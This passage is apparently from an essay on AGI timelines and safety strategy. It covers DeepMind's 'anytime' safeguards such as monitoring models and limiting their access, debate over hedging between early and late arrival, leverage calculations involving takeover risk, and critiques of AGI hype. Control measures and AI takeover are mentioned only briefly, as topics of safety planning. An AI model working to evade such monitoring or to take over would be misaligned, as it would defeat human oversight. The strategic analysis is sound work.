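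### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that by 2030 developers will build powerful AI, meaning AI that does at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because it might come so soon, they want "anytime" safety measures, which developers could put in place quickly whenever they became necessary. They focus on measures that fit today's training methods, such as monitoring what a model does and limiting what it can access.

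This approach needs very little forecasting, because a plausible early date is enough to justify it. Shah and colleagues also see no fundamental blocker that would limit current methods to human-level ability. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen would object that not seeing a blocker doesn't show AGI is near, but Shah and colleagues use the claim only as a reason to prepare.

The approach does favour early dates, because it leaves out slower research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that some other kinds of safety research could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. If AGI arrives in 2045, a company that always preferred quick measures will have missed almost twenty years when it could have developed better ones. That may be sensible for one company, as long as somebody else does the slower research.

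Their plan also assumes that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. The plan allows for very fast progress in calendar time, as long as developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models before building a much more capable one. If AGI depends on one missing idea, this assumption could fail when somebody finds it, because AI's abilities might then leap ahead even though computing power had grown smoothly. An unknown obstacle is therefore more dangerous for the plan when researchers overcome it than while it delays AGI. Shah and colleagues concede that a single step from today's chatbots to AI that replaces all human work would very likely bring some major problem they hadn't foreseen.

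### Dividing work between early and late arrival

In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord recommends that people working to make AI go well spread their efforts across early and late arrival. He thinks governments and universities should do more to hedge against early arrival, giving it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that AI safety specialists may already lean too far that way. Slow projects can grow enormously given time. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities.

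He also points out that if transformative AI arrives late, the world will be very different by then. American export controls on chips, for example, might help the United States stay ahead if AI arrives in 2028. But the controls also encourage China to build its own chip industry, so they could backfire if AI arrives in 2035, when China would have had 13 years to build one.

In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the Forethought essay, one reader agreed that timelines are uncertain but argued that most people should still focus on early arrival. The main reason was *leverage*, the difference a given effort makes if a particular scenario comes true. The reader thought leverage would be higher if AI arrives early because the risk would be greater, fewer people would have worked on the problems, and it is easier to plan for a world much like today's. Work on early arrival also tends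 to stay useful if AI comes late, whereas slow projects may be useless if it comes early.

An invented example shows how leverage combines with probability. Suppose a quick project is worth 3 units if AI arrives within five years and 1 if it arrives later, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years and 2 if it arrives later. Let p be the chance of arrival within five years. The quick project is then worth 3p + (1 − p) on average and the slow one 2(1 − p), so the quick project is better when p exceeds 25%. Ord puts this chance at about 20% for transformative AI and would choose the slow project. The reader, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, would choose the quick one. If the quick project were worth nothing in a late arrival, the break-even point would rise to 40%. People who agree about leverage therefore still need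 a rough probability.

Planners may disagree about which timeline to focus on, because their leverage in each depends on what they can do. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 and 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize extreme power. A researcher who could reduce takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers can achieve this larger reduction. Funders have more leverage in the 2035 scenario, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions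 of dollars well by 2027. These estimates are rough, and the value of the future is at least as hard to judge as AI's arrival date.

A simple calculation gives some support to Benson-Tilsen's worry that funders who all act on one consensus will neglect slow projects. Suppose the benefit from each type of project grows with the square root of its funding, and quick projects produce one and a half times as much benefit as slow ones for the same amount. The best split of 100 units is then about 69 for quick projects and 31 for slow ones. If ten funders with 10 units each all choose quick projects because they rank higher, the total benefit is 17% below the maximum. A single funder who switched to slow projects would recover almost four-fifths of the loss. Funders should therefore consider what others already support as well as the forecasts.

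Another reader in the discussion disputed Ord's view that AI safety specialists hedge well against early arrival. If AI comes soon, the reader argued, research on many of the problems won't finish in time, so more people should work on delaying AI. A successful delay would make slow projects more valuable. Governments, too, can try to change the arrival date as well as plan around it.

### Who benefits from an uncertain date?

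Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that uncertainty about AGI helps the people who promote it. Ordinary hype convinces investors that they must act before an opportunity disappears, and it often ends in disappointment. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check the promise now, so attention and investment continue. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that the promise makes regulation look obsolete and private companies look like the rightful guardians of humanity's future.

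The criticism is fair, because a forecast that can move later every year is hard to prove wrong. Predictions can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, who said his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because chip companies feared falling behind it.

But the criticism applies better to vague promises than to many of these forecasts. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which people will soon be able to check. If near dates create urgency and distant dates avoid checks, promoters can benefit from almost any date. Their interests are a reason to examine the evidence for a forecast, but they don't show whether it is too early or too late.

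Conflicts of interest are at least as serious a concern for capability thresholds, because companies usually choose the thresholds and test their own models against them. After its economic games, RAND recommended that governments learn to evaluate the most advanced AI systems independently instead of relying on companies' reports. Independent tests would make it harder for a company to understate a dangerous ability, regardless of what it had predicted about AGI.
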